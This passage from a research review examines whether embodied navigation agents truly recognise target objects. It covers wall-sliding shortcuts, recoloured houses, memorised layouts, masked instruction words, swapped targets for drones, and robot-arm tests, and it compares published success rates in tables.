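| Compares their parts by cross-attention, after pretraining on relative position | 90.5% | 81.7% |

Agents that encoded the images separately did badly whether sliding was on or off. The same network had reached 29.2% in its original study, which used larger turns, a different reward and other test episodes. With sliding on, agents that stacked the images seemed almost as good as the pretrained agent, but their success fell by about half or more when sliding was off. The cross-attention agent never succeeded without its pretraining.

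An earlier agent, FGPrompt, used the stacked design with patch rearrangement and reached a reported 92% success without pretraining. Monaci and colleagues found that its code left sliding on, the simulator's default, and they conclude that this setting accounts for most of the success of such small agents. They also checked the code of both 2022 studies and found sliding off, so those results on object names do not depend on it. Their list of checked agents does not include PSL.

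#### What survived without sliding

Agents trained with sliding could glide along walls as a shortcut. Without sliding, they mostly ran out of time, usually because they got stuck far from the goal.

Agents trained with sliding had also learned skills that still worked without it. When the researchers turned sliding off only for the test, the agent with patch rearrangement succeeded in 54.6% of episodes, compared with 31.7% for an agent trained without sliding from the start. Another 100 million steps of training with sliding off raised the first agent's success rate to 65.7%.

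Monaci and colleagues then transferred parts of the agent separately. Success was 38.5% when they kept the sliding agent's visual network, continued training it, and trained the rest from scratch. It was at most 6.1% when they kept only the memory and policy. So some of what transferred was in the visual network, even though the sliding setting affects only movement. They suggest that an agent that keeps getting stuck rarely sees its goal, so it gets little practice comparing the goal with its own view.

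Help with movement can therefore improve an agent's visual network, as the advisor in the 2019 study may have done.

#### Position estimates inside the agent

The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, on an agent's frozen encodings to predict where the goal camera was relative to the agent's camera and how much the two views overlapped.

Using encodings from the agent with patch rearrangement, the probe was right to within 2 m and 20 degrees for 41.6% of image pairs when the agent had trained with sliding, and for 31.9% when it had not. The probe's accuracy was 41.4% when the whole agent was transferred and continued training without sliding, and between 26% and 30% with separate encoding. The researchers see a clear correlation between these figures and navigation success.

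The correlation is weaker than that suggests. With sliding on, the agent that stacked its images without rearranging them reached 83.2% of its goals, while the agent with the *Zero Experience Required* network reached 12.5%. Yet the probe scored almost the same on both, 29.3% on the first and 29.6% on the second. At a stricter limit of 1 m and 10 degrees, the first agent's score was higher, as expected, but only slightly (11.4% against 9.0%). Either the first agent relied on information that the probe did not measure, or the probe measured the relevant information poorly.

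None of the study's probes tested for objects, but the study does show that geometry matters a great deal for scene goals. This makes it more plausible that an agent could ignore what the pictures depict.

### Scoring the final view

Most of these tests check only where the agent stops. Deng, Yuan and Fang (2026), in *AnyImageNav*, also measure how far the agent's final position and direction are from those of the camera that took the goal picture, because a robot that has to pick up the object in a photograph needs to be in the right place and facing the right way.

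Their system needs no navigation training, but it needs a depth camera and a reading of its own position. It explores towards areas that resemble the goal picture. Once the resemblance is strong enough, a separate 3D model matches points in the goal picture with points in the agent's recent images and calculates where the goal camera stood. The system reached 93.1% of scene goals in Gibson, with a position error of 0.27 m and a heading error of 3.41 degrees. When the pictures showed particular objects in HM3D, it succeeded in 82.6% of episodes, with errors of 0.21 m and 1.23 degrees.

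Measuring the direction an agent faces would detect one that stops near the oven while looking at a book. It would not show that an agent recognises ovens, because the last stage of this system matches points without identifying any object. If anything, a very precise score favours the geometric matching that the term "semantic neglect" refers to. The measure also does not apply directly when the goal is an object name, because "oven" does not specify a direction to face.

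### What the encoder brings

CLIP learned which pictures match the word "sofa" before the agent's training began. When an agent trained on scene goals succeeds with that word, its success therefore cannot show that it learned the meaning by navigating. This is especially clear for PSL, which never receives the word's encoding. Instead, CLIP finds stored pictures that match the word, and the agent looks for a place that resembles them, much as it did in training.

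Transfer to object names still requires more than success on scene goals. The word "sofa" doesn't depict a view in the building, so the agent has no exact layout to match. If the goal affects where the agent goes, the agent must be responding to something that many pictures of sofas share.

How much of this the agent learned depends on the design. ZSON's camera images do not go through CLIP, so the agent had to learn to connect CLIP's goal encodings to what it sees. PSL uses CLIP to encode both the goal and the view. If the goal is a sofa, the two encodings are already more similar when a sofa is in view, and training may only have taught the agent to move in ways that increase that similarity. PSL navigates better, but its score is weaker evidence that navigation training taught the agent to recognise anything. Where the recognition came from hardly matters to someone who wants a robot to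 fetch a towel, as long as the robot stops because a towel is there.

The harder problem is that the shared feature may be the room rather than the object. Pictures of toilets are nearly always pictures of bathrooms, both in CLIP's training data and among the agent's goal pictures, so leaving room names out of training does not remove the link between object and room. A simple test would be to give the agent the encoding of "bathroom" and measure how often it stops at a toilet, but none of these studies reports one. If it stopped at toilets almost as often as it does with the encoding of "toilet", finding the room would explain most of its success. If it did much worse, the encoding of "toilet" must contain information that "bathroom" does not, perhaps about which way to turn once the agent is inside.

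## Changing the surroundings and keeping the object

Another way to test whether an agent recognises an object or relies on the room around it is to change the room and leave the object alone. Repainting the kitchen should only slightly reduce an agent's success at finding the fridge if it recognises fridges, and reduce it much more if it relies on how kitchens look.

A drop in success can have several causes. New walls can send the agent to the wrong room or make it lose track of where it is. They can also interfere with recognition, because the agent's image encoder processes the fridge together with the wall behind it. The type of failure can therefore be more informative than the failure rate.

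### Houses with a colour for each room

Hoftijzer and colleagues built their colour-coded houses from ProcTHOR-10k, a set of 10,000 computer-generated homes that experimenters can edit. Each house had a kitchen, a bedroom and a living room, with three possible targets in each:

- a fridge, a kettle and an apple in the kitchen;
- a sofa, a television and a newspaper in the living room;
- a bed, a dresser and an alarm clock in the bedroom.

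Each target appeared exactly once, in its usual room. All objects of the same kind, such as fridges, were copies of one 3D model, and the researchers removed all windows and wall decorations. In the 20 training houses, the walls were red in kitchens, green in bedrooms and blue in living rooms.

The agent, EmbCLIP, passes its camera image through a frozen copy of CLIP and learns to navigate by reinforcement learning. It succeeded if it took the "done" action within 1 m of the target while the target was visible.

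The researchers tested the agent in five new layouts, so it could not have memorised where things were. They made four test sets of 1,080 episodes each, with zero, one, two or three rooms repainted, always starting with the target's room. The new colours came from the same three colours as before, so a red kitchen became green or blue. The agent had therefore seen every colour before, but not in that kind of room.

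Repainting the target's room, and changing nothing else in the houses, cut success from 68% to 30% and SPL from 0.39 to 0.13. Both tests used the same five layouts, so the choice of layouts is unlikely to explain a fall this large. With so few layouts, though, the exact percentages could be quite different in other houses.

### Deceptive colours and short episodes

When the researchers repainted more than one room, the colour the agent had learned to associate with the target's room sometimes ended up in a different room. They call this a deceptive change. For example, if the target is a bed and the living room is now green, an agent that has learned to look for green walls will go to the living room. In a nondeceptive change, no room has the learned colour.

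Deceptive changes reduced success the most, even compared with nondeceptive changes to more rooms. Average success also fell as more rooms were repainted, but this may be partly because changes to more rooms were more often deceptive. Each additional room could take one of two new colours, one of which was the learned colour. If all possible colourings were equally common, half of the two-room changes and three-quarters of the three-room changes would be deceptive.

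Episodes with deceptive changes mostly failed, but they were also shorter than those with nondeceptive changes. The target's room has an unfamiliar colour in both cases, so the difference must come from the changes to the other rooms. An agent that has learned to look for green walls would go straight to the green room and end the episode there, but would keep wandering if no room was green. Confusion about unfamiliar rooms would not by itself make the agent finish sooner when another room is green. This is strong evidence that wall colour determined where the agent searched.

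### Did colour also control stopping?

Each episode ended after 500 steps unless the agent ended it sooner, so a failure in fewer steps means the agent chose "done" in the wrong place. In one example, an agent looking for a bed entered a green living room and ended the episode when it saw the sofa. It may have mistaken the sofa for a bed, or it may have been ready to stop at any large piece of furniture in a green room.

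The agent may also have given up. Hoftijzer and colleagues suggest that it searches the wrong room, fails to find the target and then ends the episode. Each step deducts 0.01 points and only finding the target earns the large reward of 10, so an agent that no longer expects to find a bed loses less by stopping. It might still recognise beds perfectly well. The average episode length does not distinguish these explanations.

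The nondeceptive failures may be stronger evidence against recognition than the deceptive ones. When only the target's room changed colour, no room had the learned colour, and the researchers say that the agent then explores the whole house. If so, it must often have entered the target's room, which contained an object identical to the ones it had trained on, yet it succeeded only 30% of the time. An agent that searched only one of the three rooms at random, and otherwise did as well as before, would succeed about 23% of the time (68% divided by three).

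An agent is much less likely to miss a fridge or a bed than an apple or a kettle. Perhaps CLIP encodes a fridge against a green wall so differently that the agent no longer responded to it. But the claim that the agent explored the whole house is based on longer episodes and a few example paths, so it may have seen the targets less often than assumed here.

Starting the agent in the repainted room, with the target in view, would settle much of this. *LCLA* (2026) describes a similar protocol for a real robot. In each trial, at least two objects are visible, including the one the instruction names and a distractor that differs in category or appearance. Testers use six starting positions, six target positions and varied backgrounds, and run each arrangement once with the target on the left of the camera image and once with it on the right. The robot hardly has to search, so whether it approaches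 the right object depends mainly on whether it can identify that object.

### A remedy that changes the encoding

Hoftijzer and colleagues also tried to stop the agent from relying on colour, without repainting the training houses. The difference between CLIP's encodings of the phrases "red wall" and "green wall" should indicate roughly how an image's encoding would change if the walls changed from green to red. At each training step, they replaced the image encoding $I$ with

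$$I' = I + \alpha\,(T_i - T_j),$$

where $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the encodings of two wall colours and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Three colours give six ordered pairs, and the program picked one at random each time. The same kitchen therefore seemed to keep changing colour, which made colour a poor guide to the room.

The method needs an agent that passes CLIP's image encoding directly to its memory, so the researchers used a different version of EmbCLIP. This version was weaker to begin with.

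| Agent | Training colours | Target's room repainted |
|---|---|---|
| EmbCLIP, version in the main test | 68% | 30% |
| EmbCLIP, version that suits the remedy | 45% | 14% |
| The same version with the remedy | 39% | 30% |

The remedy more than doubled success in repainted houses but lowered it by six points in houses with the training colours. It only brought the weaker version up to the 30% that the stronger version had achieved without it. The agent became less dependent on wall colour, but it is unknown what it used instead. It could have been other furniture in the room as easily as the target.

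To use this method, someone also has to know about the shortcut and be able to describe it. The researchers tuned $\alpha$ for this particular cue, and they acknowledge that in a simulator with editable walls they could simply vary the colours during training. They hope the method will help with subtler regularities, such as pillows always being on beds, but did not test it on any.

The experiment shows that an agent can learn to follow wall colour, but not that agents usually do, because the researchers planted a cue that identified the room perfectly and provided only 20 houses to learn from. Recognising objects should have been unusually easy, since each kind of object had a single model and there was only one fridge to learn. The agent still relied on colour, perhaps because a red wall is visible from much farther away than a kettle.

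### Memorised layouts

An agent may not need to look for anything in a house it knows. In *THDA*, Maksymets, Cartillier and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in 61 scanned buildings from Matterport3D, the same collection the 2019 study used. After up to 150 million steps, the agent succeeded in 94% of episodes in those buildings and 8% in new ones.

The researchers conclude that the agent had memorised the training buildings. In one episode it started many rooms from the nearest toilet, which it could not see, and took close to the shortest path without searching or turning back. Its SPL was 66% in the training buildings and under 2% in new ones. A smaller image encoder did not help, as the agent then reached 98% in the training buildings and 7.7% in new ones.

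The usual reward encourages this because it is higher when an agent reaches the target quickly, which penalises looking around. But an agent in a new building has to look around to find anything. To address this, the researchers replaced the colour images with masks from a separate network that marks the pixels belonging to each kind of object. They also rewarded the agent for exploring until it had seen the target, and only then for approaching it. Later they removed every mask except the target's. The table gives the success rate of the best saved version of the agent for each kind of building.

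| What the agent sees and the reward it gets | Training buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and depth; reward for speed | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| Depth and masks for all target kinds; reward for speed | 95.7% | 10.2% |
| Depth and masks for all target kinds; reward for exploring first | 85.0% | 14.5% |
| Depth and the target's mask; reward for exploring first | 79.2% | 20.0% |
| The same, but with a perfectly accurate mask | 97.2% | 40.7% |

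Taking information away from the agent made it better in new buildings, presumably because it had fewer details for recognising familiar places. The last row shows that identification was also a major problem. With a perfect mask, the agent succeeded about twice as often in new buildings, although it still failed more than half the time.

#### Putting new objects in old houses

The researchers then tried to prevent memorisation by changing where the targets were. They took 3D scans of household objects such as mugs and pliers, enlarged them five times and put them on the floor at random places in the training buildings, so the agent could no longer tell from the floor plan where to go. Each episode had up to five kinds of object, with up to three copies of each, and one kind was the target.

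An agent that practised on these objects before training on the usual targets succeeded in 28.4% of episodes in new buildings, up from 20.0%. On the benchmark's separate test set, success rose from 21.2% to 27.4%.

The agent's results before it trained on the usual targets are more relevant to memorisation. On inserted objects, its SPL was 0.45 in the training buildings and 0.41 in new ones. But the new buildings contained copies of the same scanned objects, and the masking network outlined them almost as well as in training. For the usual targets, the average overlap between the predicted and true outlines fell from 37% to 16% in new buildings. The small loss on inserted objects therefore reflects easier identification as well as less memorisation.

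In a transfer test on the usual targets, the same agent succeeded 11.4% of the time. It had learned to search a building and approach whatever the mask marked, and this worked to some extent when the mask marked a chair instead of a mug. But the agent relied on the masking network to recognise a chair, much as PSL relied on CLIP.

An agent can avoid memorising its training buildings even when there are few of them. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation* (Ye, Batra and colleagues, 2021) also used Matterport3D and rewarded its agent for exploring, but added extra prediction tasks, such as working out which actions connect two views. With correct object labels, one version succeeded in 56% of episodes in training buildings and 58% in new ones, so it could evidently search a new building about as well as a familiar one. With labels from a trained network, identification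 errors reduced its success in new buildings to 31%.

The colour and layout results concern earlier agents that learned to navigate in a few dozen houses. Many newer agents rely on foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images or text. Some of these agents never train in houses, so they have no training buildings to memorise, but they may still depend on the surroundings in other ways.

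### Repainting houses for agents with pretrained vision

Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, changed one visual feature of a house at a time. They used five ProcTHOR houses, each with one fixed target, such as a bed or a fridge. They trained eight types of agent five times each in every house, 200 agents in total. They then tested each agent in altered versions of its own house, from the same 25 starting positions and with the floor plan and object positions unchanged.

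Changing the surfaces of the walls, floors and ceilings had by far the largest effect, reducing average success from 94% to 66%. Success stayed between 89% and 94% when the researchers changed the lighting, the sky or the other objects, or added clutter. For one type of agent, replacing the target itself reduced success about as much as changing the surfaces did.

Some agents used DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a large collection of pictures and kept frozen while the agents trained. The table compares two of these with an agent that learned its own encoder. "All changes" includes a new model of the target in the four houses where one would fit.

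| Agent | Original house | New surfaces only | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own encoder, no planning | 94% | 59% | 29% |
| DINOv2, no planning | 92% | 72% | 66% |
| DINOv2, plans ahead with a learned model | 99% | 89% | 83% |

Pretrained vision reduced the dependence on surfaces but did not remove it. The agent that plans ahead also differs from the others in its learning method and size, so its better result may not be due to planning.

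The effect varied widely between houses. New surfaces lowered success from 96% to 87% in one house and from 90% to 32% in another. Each house had only one new set of surfaces, so we cannot tell whether the larger drop was due to the house or to the materials chosen for it. The size of the visual change does not explain the difference, because among the versions with new surfaces, the shift in image colours hardly predicted how much success fell.

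These agents had even less need to recognise their target than the one in the colour-coded houses. The target never moved, so an agent could learn a route to it, and may have used the walls to work out where it was along that route. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. The agents also had no stop action, and an episode succeeded as soon as the agent was within 1.5 m of the target with the target in view. Testing an agent among new walls therefore doesn't show whether it can recognise a bed, because it could get lost despite having that ability or succeed just by remembering the route.

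*NavTrust* (2026) reports that seven recent agents performed substantially worse when researchers corrupted their colour images, depth readings or instructions. Corrupting an image degrades the view of both the object and its surroundings, so worse performance on corrupted images does not show that an agent relied on the surroundings.

### Moving the furniture between searches

*EvoNav-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use language models or vision-language models to decide where to go. Each agent searches one house for three to five targets in turn and remembers what it has seen. Between searches, the program has a 50% chance of rearranging the furniture in one room, out of the agent's sight and without telling it.

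The evaluation covered 365 searches in 90 houses. The researchers compared three published agents with three simple systems of their own that differ in how they handle their memory of objects. They ran each agent and system with correct object labels from the simulator and again with labels from vision models. The table gives success rates for targets that had moved and targets that had not.

| Agent | Correct labels, moved | Correct labels, not moved | Vision models, moved | Vision models, not moved |
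|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGoal | 12.8% | 18.7% | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| 3D-Mem | 40.4% | 56.0% | 40.4% | 48.1% |
| MSGNav | 51.4% | 64.5% | 50.7% | 57.8% |
| Simple: trusts its memory | 54.1% | 65.1% | 29.4% | 50.0% |
| Simple: starts afresh each time | 60.6% | 61.4% | 44.0% | 49.4% |
| Simple: checks its memory | 68.8% | 66.3% | 52.3% | 47.9% |

All three published agents did worse on targets that had moved. With correct labels, the system that starts afresh did about equally well on moved and unmoved targets, so the moved targets were probably not much harder to find. The other agents seem to have lost time, or stopped in the wrong place, because they remembered where the target used to be.

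The percentages are consistent with a sample of 109 moved targets and 166 others. With samples of that size, a gap between the two groups must be about 12 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps for 3D-Mem and MSGNav are just large enough with correct labels, but with vision models they are only seven or eight points and could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison with correct labels. They led each agent past a target, then asked it to find that target either in the unchanged house or after a rearrangement. In the unchanged house, agents that kept their memories did better than the system that starts afresh. After a rearrangement, the success rate of the agents that kept their memories fell substantially, while that of the other system fell by only 2.2 points.

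Both systems go to the place where they recorded the target, but only one checks whether the target is still there. If the target is gone, that system deletes the record and continues searching. With vision models, checking raised success on moved targets from 29% to 52%. The system that doesn't check may have identified the object correctly the first time, but it stops in response to a record, not to anything in view. By the definition of object recognition used here, its stopping would fail a swap test even though its detector might pass one.

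*Lifelong small-object navigation in changing object layouts* (2026) proposes counting how often an agent returns to within 1.5 m of a place where it has seen the target before, in addition to measuring success on moved targets. An agent that often returns to the old place and seldom finds the moved target is probably relying too much on its memory.

*EvoNav-Bench* moves objects only within a room, so a bed that changes position is still in the bedroom. This preserves the association between objects and rooms, which agents built on language models may depend on most. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* had two language models generate room layouts. The kinds of objects varied with the type of room, but their positions did not. An agent that searches using such a model should therefore cope fairly well when a towel moves across the bathroom, but moving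 the towel to the kitchen would be a harder test.

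## Changing the instruction or the object

An experimenter can also change the agent's written instructions instead of the building. Many of these tests use agents that follow directions such as "walk past the sofa and turn left into the bedroom". Because these directions refer to turns and rooms as well as objects, recognition is harder to isolate, but researchers can compare how strongly each kind of word affects the route.

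### Agents that cannot see or cannot read

The simplest change is to withhold a whole input. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, trained copies of existing agents with zeros in place of the camera images, the instruction, or both. Every copy still received its previous action and information about which actions were possible, such as whether a wall was in the way.

One of their benchmarks was Room-to-Room (R2R), in which an agent follows written directions through Matterport3D buildings and should stop within 3 m of the end of the route. The table gives success rates in new buildings for two ways of training. In the first, the agent always moved along the correct route, whatever action it chose. In the second, it followed its own choices and learned from its mistakes.

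| What the agent receives | Trained on the correct route | Trained on its own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Instruction only | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |
| Script: random direction, up to five steps | 16.3% | 16.3% |

With the first method, the agent that could not see did better than the one that could. With the second, the agent with both inputs scored about eight points higher than the agents with only one, so it must have made some use of what it saw, but it beat the script by only 5.5 points.

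The second benchmark is closer to object search. The agent starts somewhere in a kitchen and has to approach a fridge, a microwave or a bin, depending on the question it receives. With both the question and images, it succeeded in 77.7% of episodes in familiar kitchens and 18.1% in new ones. Its success rates fell to 35.6% and 7.5% without the question, and to 4.0% and 3.5% without images. An agent that chose among the three objects at random, but otherwise did as well as the full agent, would score about 26% and 6%. So the full agent used the question to choose its target. But its images came with a correct label for every pixel, so it did not have to learn what a fridge looks like.

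In a third benchmark, the agent has to reach an object to answer a question about it, such as the colour of a bathtub. An agent given neither images nor the question, starting 10 actions away, finished an average of 0.89 m from the object, while the full agent finished 0.97 m away. Thomason and colleagues note that an agent can memorise rules such as moving forward an average number of steps. On short routes, this may be enough to end up near the target. The routes in the 2019 test took 5 to 25 actions, so it would have been useful to test a blind agent with the same advisor as well.

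### Masking the words for objects

Removing only some of the words is more informative. In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) tested agents trained on intact instructions by masking every noun in the test instructions. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen words. They also left the instructions intact and hid the objects mentioned, filling each object's box in the camera image with the average surrounding colour. As a control for this, they hid the same number of random objects.

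The table shows results for six indoor agents in new buildings. The first four follow R2R directions, and the last two follow the longer directions of a related benchmark, Room-across-Room (RxR). The changes are relative, so −36% means the agent lost 36% of its original success rate.

| Agent | Intact | Nouns masked | Random words masked | Mentioned objects hidden | Random objects hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
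| EnvDrop | 49.8% | −36% | −31% | −10% | −8% |
| FAST | 63.9% | −38% | −26% | −24% | −19% |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT | 53.3% | −21% | −8% | −5% | −3% |
| PREVALENT | 57.1% | −20% | −8% | −13% | −11% |
| CLIP-ViL | 40.2% | −48% | −35% | −19% | −16% |
| HAMT | 52.5% | −32% | −23% | −23% | −20% |

Masking nouns lowered every agent's score by 5 to 13 percentage points more than masking random words did. Hiding the mentioned objects lowered scores by only 2 to 5 points more than hiding random ones did. If an agent follows "walk past the sofa" by looking for the sofa, hiding the sofa should lower its score by more than that. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agents' ability to match words to objects is doubtful.

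The two changes are not quite equivalent. The masked nouns included "hallway" and "room", which name places that a box of flat colour cannot easily hide. On R2R, a typical panorama has about 35 visible objects and the instruction mentions about five of them, so most of the furniture was still visible and could identify the room. The box also shows that something of roughly that size is present.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the nouns with random ones, producing instructions such as "Go into the football on the left". Agents built on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did worse with random nouns than with masked ones. The agents may have looked for the wrong objects, but the random nouns may also have made the whole instruction harder to interpret.

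#### A second study with a different conclusion

Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, contrast this study with another masking study that reached a different conclusion. They describe Zhu and colleagues as finding that agents still do fairly well when the instruction mentions no objects. But Zhu and colleagues doubted that agents match words to objects because of a different test, in which they hid objects in the images and agents still succeeded more than 44% of the time on R2R and more than 32% on RxR.

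The other study, *Which way is 'right'?* (Hahn, Raj and Rehg, 2023), reports that some of the best agents rely almost entirely on nouns and ignore directions, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found that indoor agents use both. The table gives success rates on R2R in new buildings.

| Change to the instruction | VLN-BERT | AirBert | Recurrent VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 66.5% | 62.8% |
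| Nouns masked | 43.7% | 49.9% | 43.9% |
| Only words for objects masked | 50.4% | 57.5% | 54.6% |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 55.6% | 65.8% | 54.7% |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 56.1% | 66.0% | 46.7% |

The results disagree mostly because the agents work differently. VLN-BERT and AirBert are path-ranking models, which choose the route that best matches the instruction from up to 30 complete routes generated by another program. They can see everything along each route, so if only one route passes a piano, the word "piano" is enough to identify it. Recurrent VLN-BERT is a sequential agent, which has to choose each turn before it sees what lies beyond. It lost 16 points when "left" and "right" were swapped.

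Zhu and colleagues tested only sequential agents, including Recurrent VLN-BERT, which both studies found to use nouns and directions. The candidate routes may also explain some of the path-ranking models' insensitivity to turns. If the program that generated the routes used the original directions, most of the candidates may already have included the right turns. VLN-BERT still chose a successful route 30% of the time when Hahn and colleagues masked its whole instruction, and 27% when they masked all its images.

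Masking only the words for objects hurt the agents' performance less than masking all nouns, probably in part because it removed fewer words. In R2R, nouns make up 28% of an instruction, while Hahn and colleagues' object words make up only 10%. Much of the information in the nouns may therefore concern rooms and parts of the building, and using that information would not be evidence that the agents recognise objects.

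### Why whole routes are a blunt measure

All these studies score the end of a route, but an agent makes many decisions on the way and one early mistake can spoil the rest. Suppose it makes each of $n$ decisions correctly with probability $p$ and cannot recover from a mistake. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,n}.$$

An average R2R route has six viewpoints, so the agent makes six decisions, five moves and then a stop. If masking a word lowers $p$, the probability that each decision is correct, from 0.95 to 0.90, success falls from 74% to 53%. On RxR, where routes average 8.5 viewpoints, the same change lowers success from about 65% to 41%. A small effect on each decision can therefore cause a large drop in success, and the size of the drop depends on the length of the route.

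Whole-route scores can also hide an effect. An agent that has entered the wrong room will fail whether or not it can recognise the sofa at the end of the correct route. Another agent may misunderstand "sofa" and still succeed because the hallway is the only way to go.

Hahn and colleagues point out that errors accumulate for sequential agents but not for path-ranking models. This may exaggerate the difference between the two, but it cannot explain all of it, because swapping "left" and "right" caused the path-ranking models no measurable harm that a series of decisions could have magnified.

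### Testing one decision at a time

Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by examining a single decision. They use RxR because it records where in the building its annotators were when they spoke each part of the instruction. The test has five steps:

1. They cut a route short at one of its viewpoints and cut the instruction at the matching word.
2. They make a second version of the instruction that ends with an extra phrase, such as "Walk towards the couch".
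3. They give the agent one version and move it along the shortened route, overriding its choices.
4. At the last viewpoint, they record the probabilities it assigns to stopping and to moving to each neighbouring viewpoint.
5. They repeat this with the other version and compare the probabilities.

For a move $a$ at the end of a route $\tau$, the effect of adding the phrase $w$ to the instruction $I$ is

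$$P(a \mid \tau,\ I + w) - P(a \mid \tau,\ I).$$

The agent has seen and done exactly the same things in both runs, so any difference must come from the phrase. The agent also has no chance to make earlier mistakes that could affect the result.

Overriding an agent's choices could disrupt its navigation. To check, the researchers moved HAMT, the agent they studied most closely, along part of the correct route and then let it finish the full instruction alone. It succeeded in 52.9% of episodes, compared with 42.5% when it walked the whole way itself, so being moved did not seem to disrupt it.

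#### Stopping and turning

An instruction that simply ends implies that the agent should stop there. In 8,221 such cases, HAMT gave stopping an average probability of 0.65. Adding an explicit phrase such as "This is your destination" raised this to 0.72. When the instruction instead described the next step, the probability was about 0.36 lower.

None of the added stop phrases mentions an object. HAMT apparently stops largely because it has reached the end of its directions, so if they end beside a couch, stopping there is weak evidence that it recognised the couch.

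HAMT also responded strongly to instructions to turn. "Turn left and walk forward" raised the probability of moving left by 0.38, and the equivalent instruction for the right raised the probability of moving right by 0.44.

#### Moving towards objects and rooms

For objects, the researchers used 839 cases in which the object was visible and no more than 3 m away, and there were at least two neighbouring viewpoints, one of them within 15 degrees of the object's direction. They left out doors, windows and similar structures because there are often several, and it is unclear which one the phrase refers to.

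The instruction "Walk towards the [object]" raised the probability that HAMT moved in the right direction by 0.069, a small but statistically reliable effect. The spread of HAMT's errors resembled that of a simple rule that prefers to go straight ahead. Yang and colleagues suggest that HAMT may move forward when it is unsure where the object is.

The word "walk" may also contribute to the effect. The added phrase lowered the probability of stopping from 65% to 37%, and some of that difference would have gone to the correct move even if HAMT had ignored the object. With the phrase, HAMT assigned about 12% of its total probability to moves towards the object, or roughly 19% of the probability it assigned to moving. Without the phrase, the share of movement probability assigned to those moves was between 12% and 15%, depending on whether the reported effect includes the probability of stopping.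 A better control would compare "walk towards the couch" with "walk towards the table" at the same viewpoint, so that only the object changed.

In 8,614 cases where a neighbouring viewpoint was in a different kind of room, the room test added a phrase such as "Walk towards the kitchen" and measured how much closer HAMT's next move would bring it to the nearest viewpoint in the named kind of room. The phrase improved this by 0.26 m on average, but HAMT's expected move still took it 0.15 m farther from that viewpoint. The 0.26 can't be compared with the 0.069 for objects, because the first is a distance and the second is a probability. When the room was several viewpoints away, the phrase had little or no effect.

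Yang and colleagues describe the relationships for both objects and rooms as modest. They also compare three agents by the average probability each assigned to the correct moves given the added phrase.

| Agent | Stop | Turn | Object | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | 62.7% | 27.1% | 11.1% | 23.6% |
| EnvDrop with CLIP | 66.8% | 27.5% | 12.8% | 26.8% |
| HAMT | 71.7% | 43.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |

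The table lists the agents in order of their success on full RxR routes. HAMT's main advantage over the other two was in turning, and it did slightly worse on objects than EnvDrop with CLIP. A higher success rate on full routes is therefore poor evidence of better object recognition, at least among these agents. Scores can't be compared across columns, because the number of correct moves and the score an agent would get by guessing both vary between tests.

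### Naming a different target

Adding "walk towards the couch" tests an agent's response to one extra phrase, while swapping the target tests whether the agent goes somewhere else when given a different target. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Is Not Finding*, swapped targets for simulated drones on CityNav, a benchmark built from scans of Birmingham and Cambridge. Its instructions describe a target, such as a car or a building, by its position relative to named streets and buildings, and the drone has to stop within 20 m of the target.

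The researchers replaced the first mention of the target with a phrase for another kind of object, such as "parking lot" for "building", and kept the landmarks. They used 386 episodes in which exactly one object of the new kind was near the same landmarks and more than 20 m from the old target. The median distance between the old and new targets was 40 m.

Three of the five trained systems stopped in the same place with either instruction in most episodes. HETT, one of the two strongest, moved its stopping point by a median of 4 m. The other, FlightGPT, which is built on a vision-language model, moved its stopping point by 18 m but got no closer to the right object. It reached the new target in 15.8% of episodes with the original instruction, which did not ask for it, and in 15.3% with the new one. A change in stopping point alone is therefore not evidence that an agent recognises the object.

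The drones seem to have learned to find the landmarks, much like an indoor agent that finds the bathroom and stops without looking for the towel. A rule that flies to the average position of the named landmarks succeeded in 40.2% of ordinary test episodes, compared with 25.9% for HETT and 24.2% for FlightGPT. In 21.5% of all episodes, HETT came within 20 m of its target and then stopped too far away.

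Since the researchers changed only the first mention of the target, some of the new instructions may have contradicted themselves, but a system could still follow many of them. Li and colleagues added a final step to HETT in which a vision-language model looks for the target in a view with the landmarks marked. This version reached the new object 10.1% of the time with the original instruction and 30.6% with the new one. The test used large objects seen from 50 m up, so indoor agents might respond better to a change of target, but the same swap would be easy to make in a house.

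#### Evidence from robot arms

Researchers have run closer versions of this test on manipulation, where the robot is an arm that picks things up. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They first removed the instruction on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded in 69.1% of tasks, down from 97.1%. In a group of tasks that all used the same scene, its success rate without instructions was only 10.0%. In the other groups, the scene evidently indicated much of what the robot was supposed to do.

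They then asked for different objects in the familiar scenes and counted how often the gripper touched the one they had named.

| Model | Touched the named object | Touched the object from the training task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% |

The object from training is a strong distractor. In one group of tasks, the researchers removed it without changing the instruction, and the average rate of touching the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. The models could evidently reach the named object more often than they did at first. Some of the improvement may have come from the arm having fewer objects to touch, so it would be useful to compare the new rate with that of a random choice among the remaining objects.

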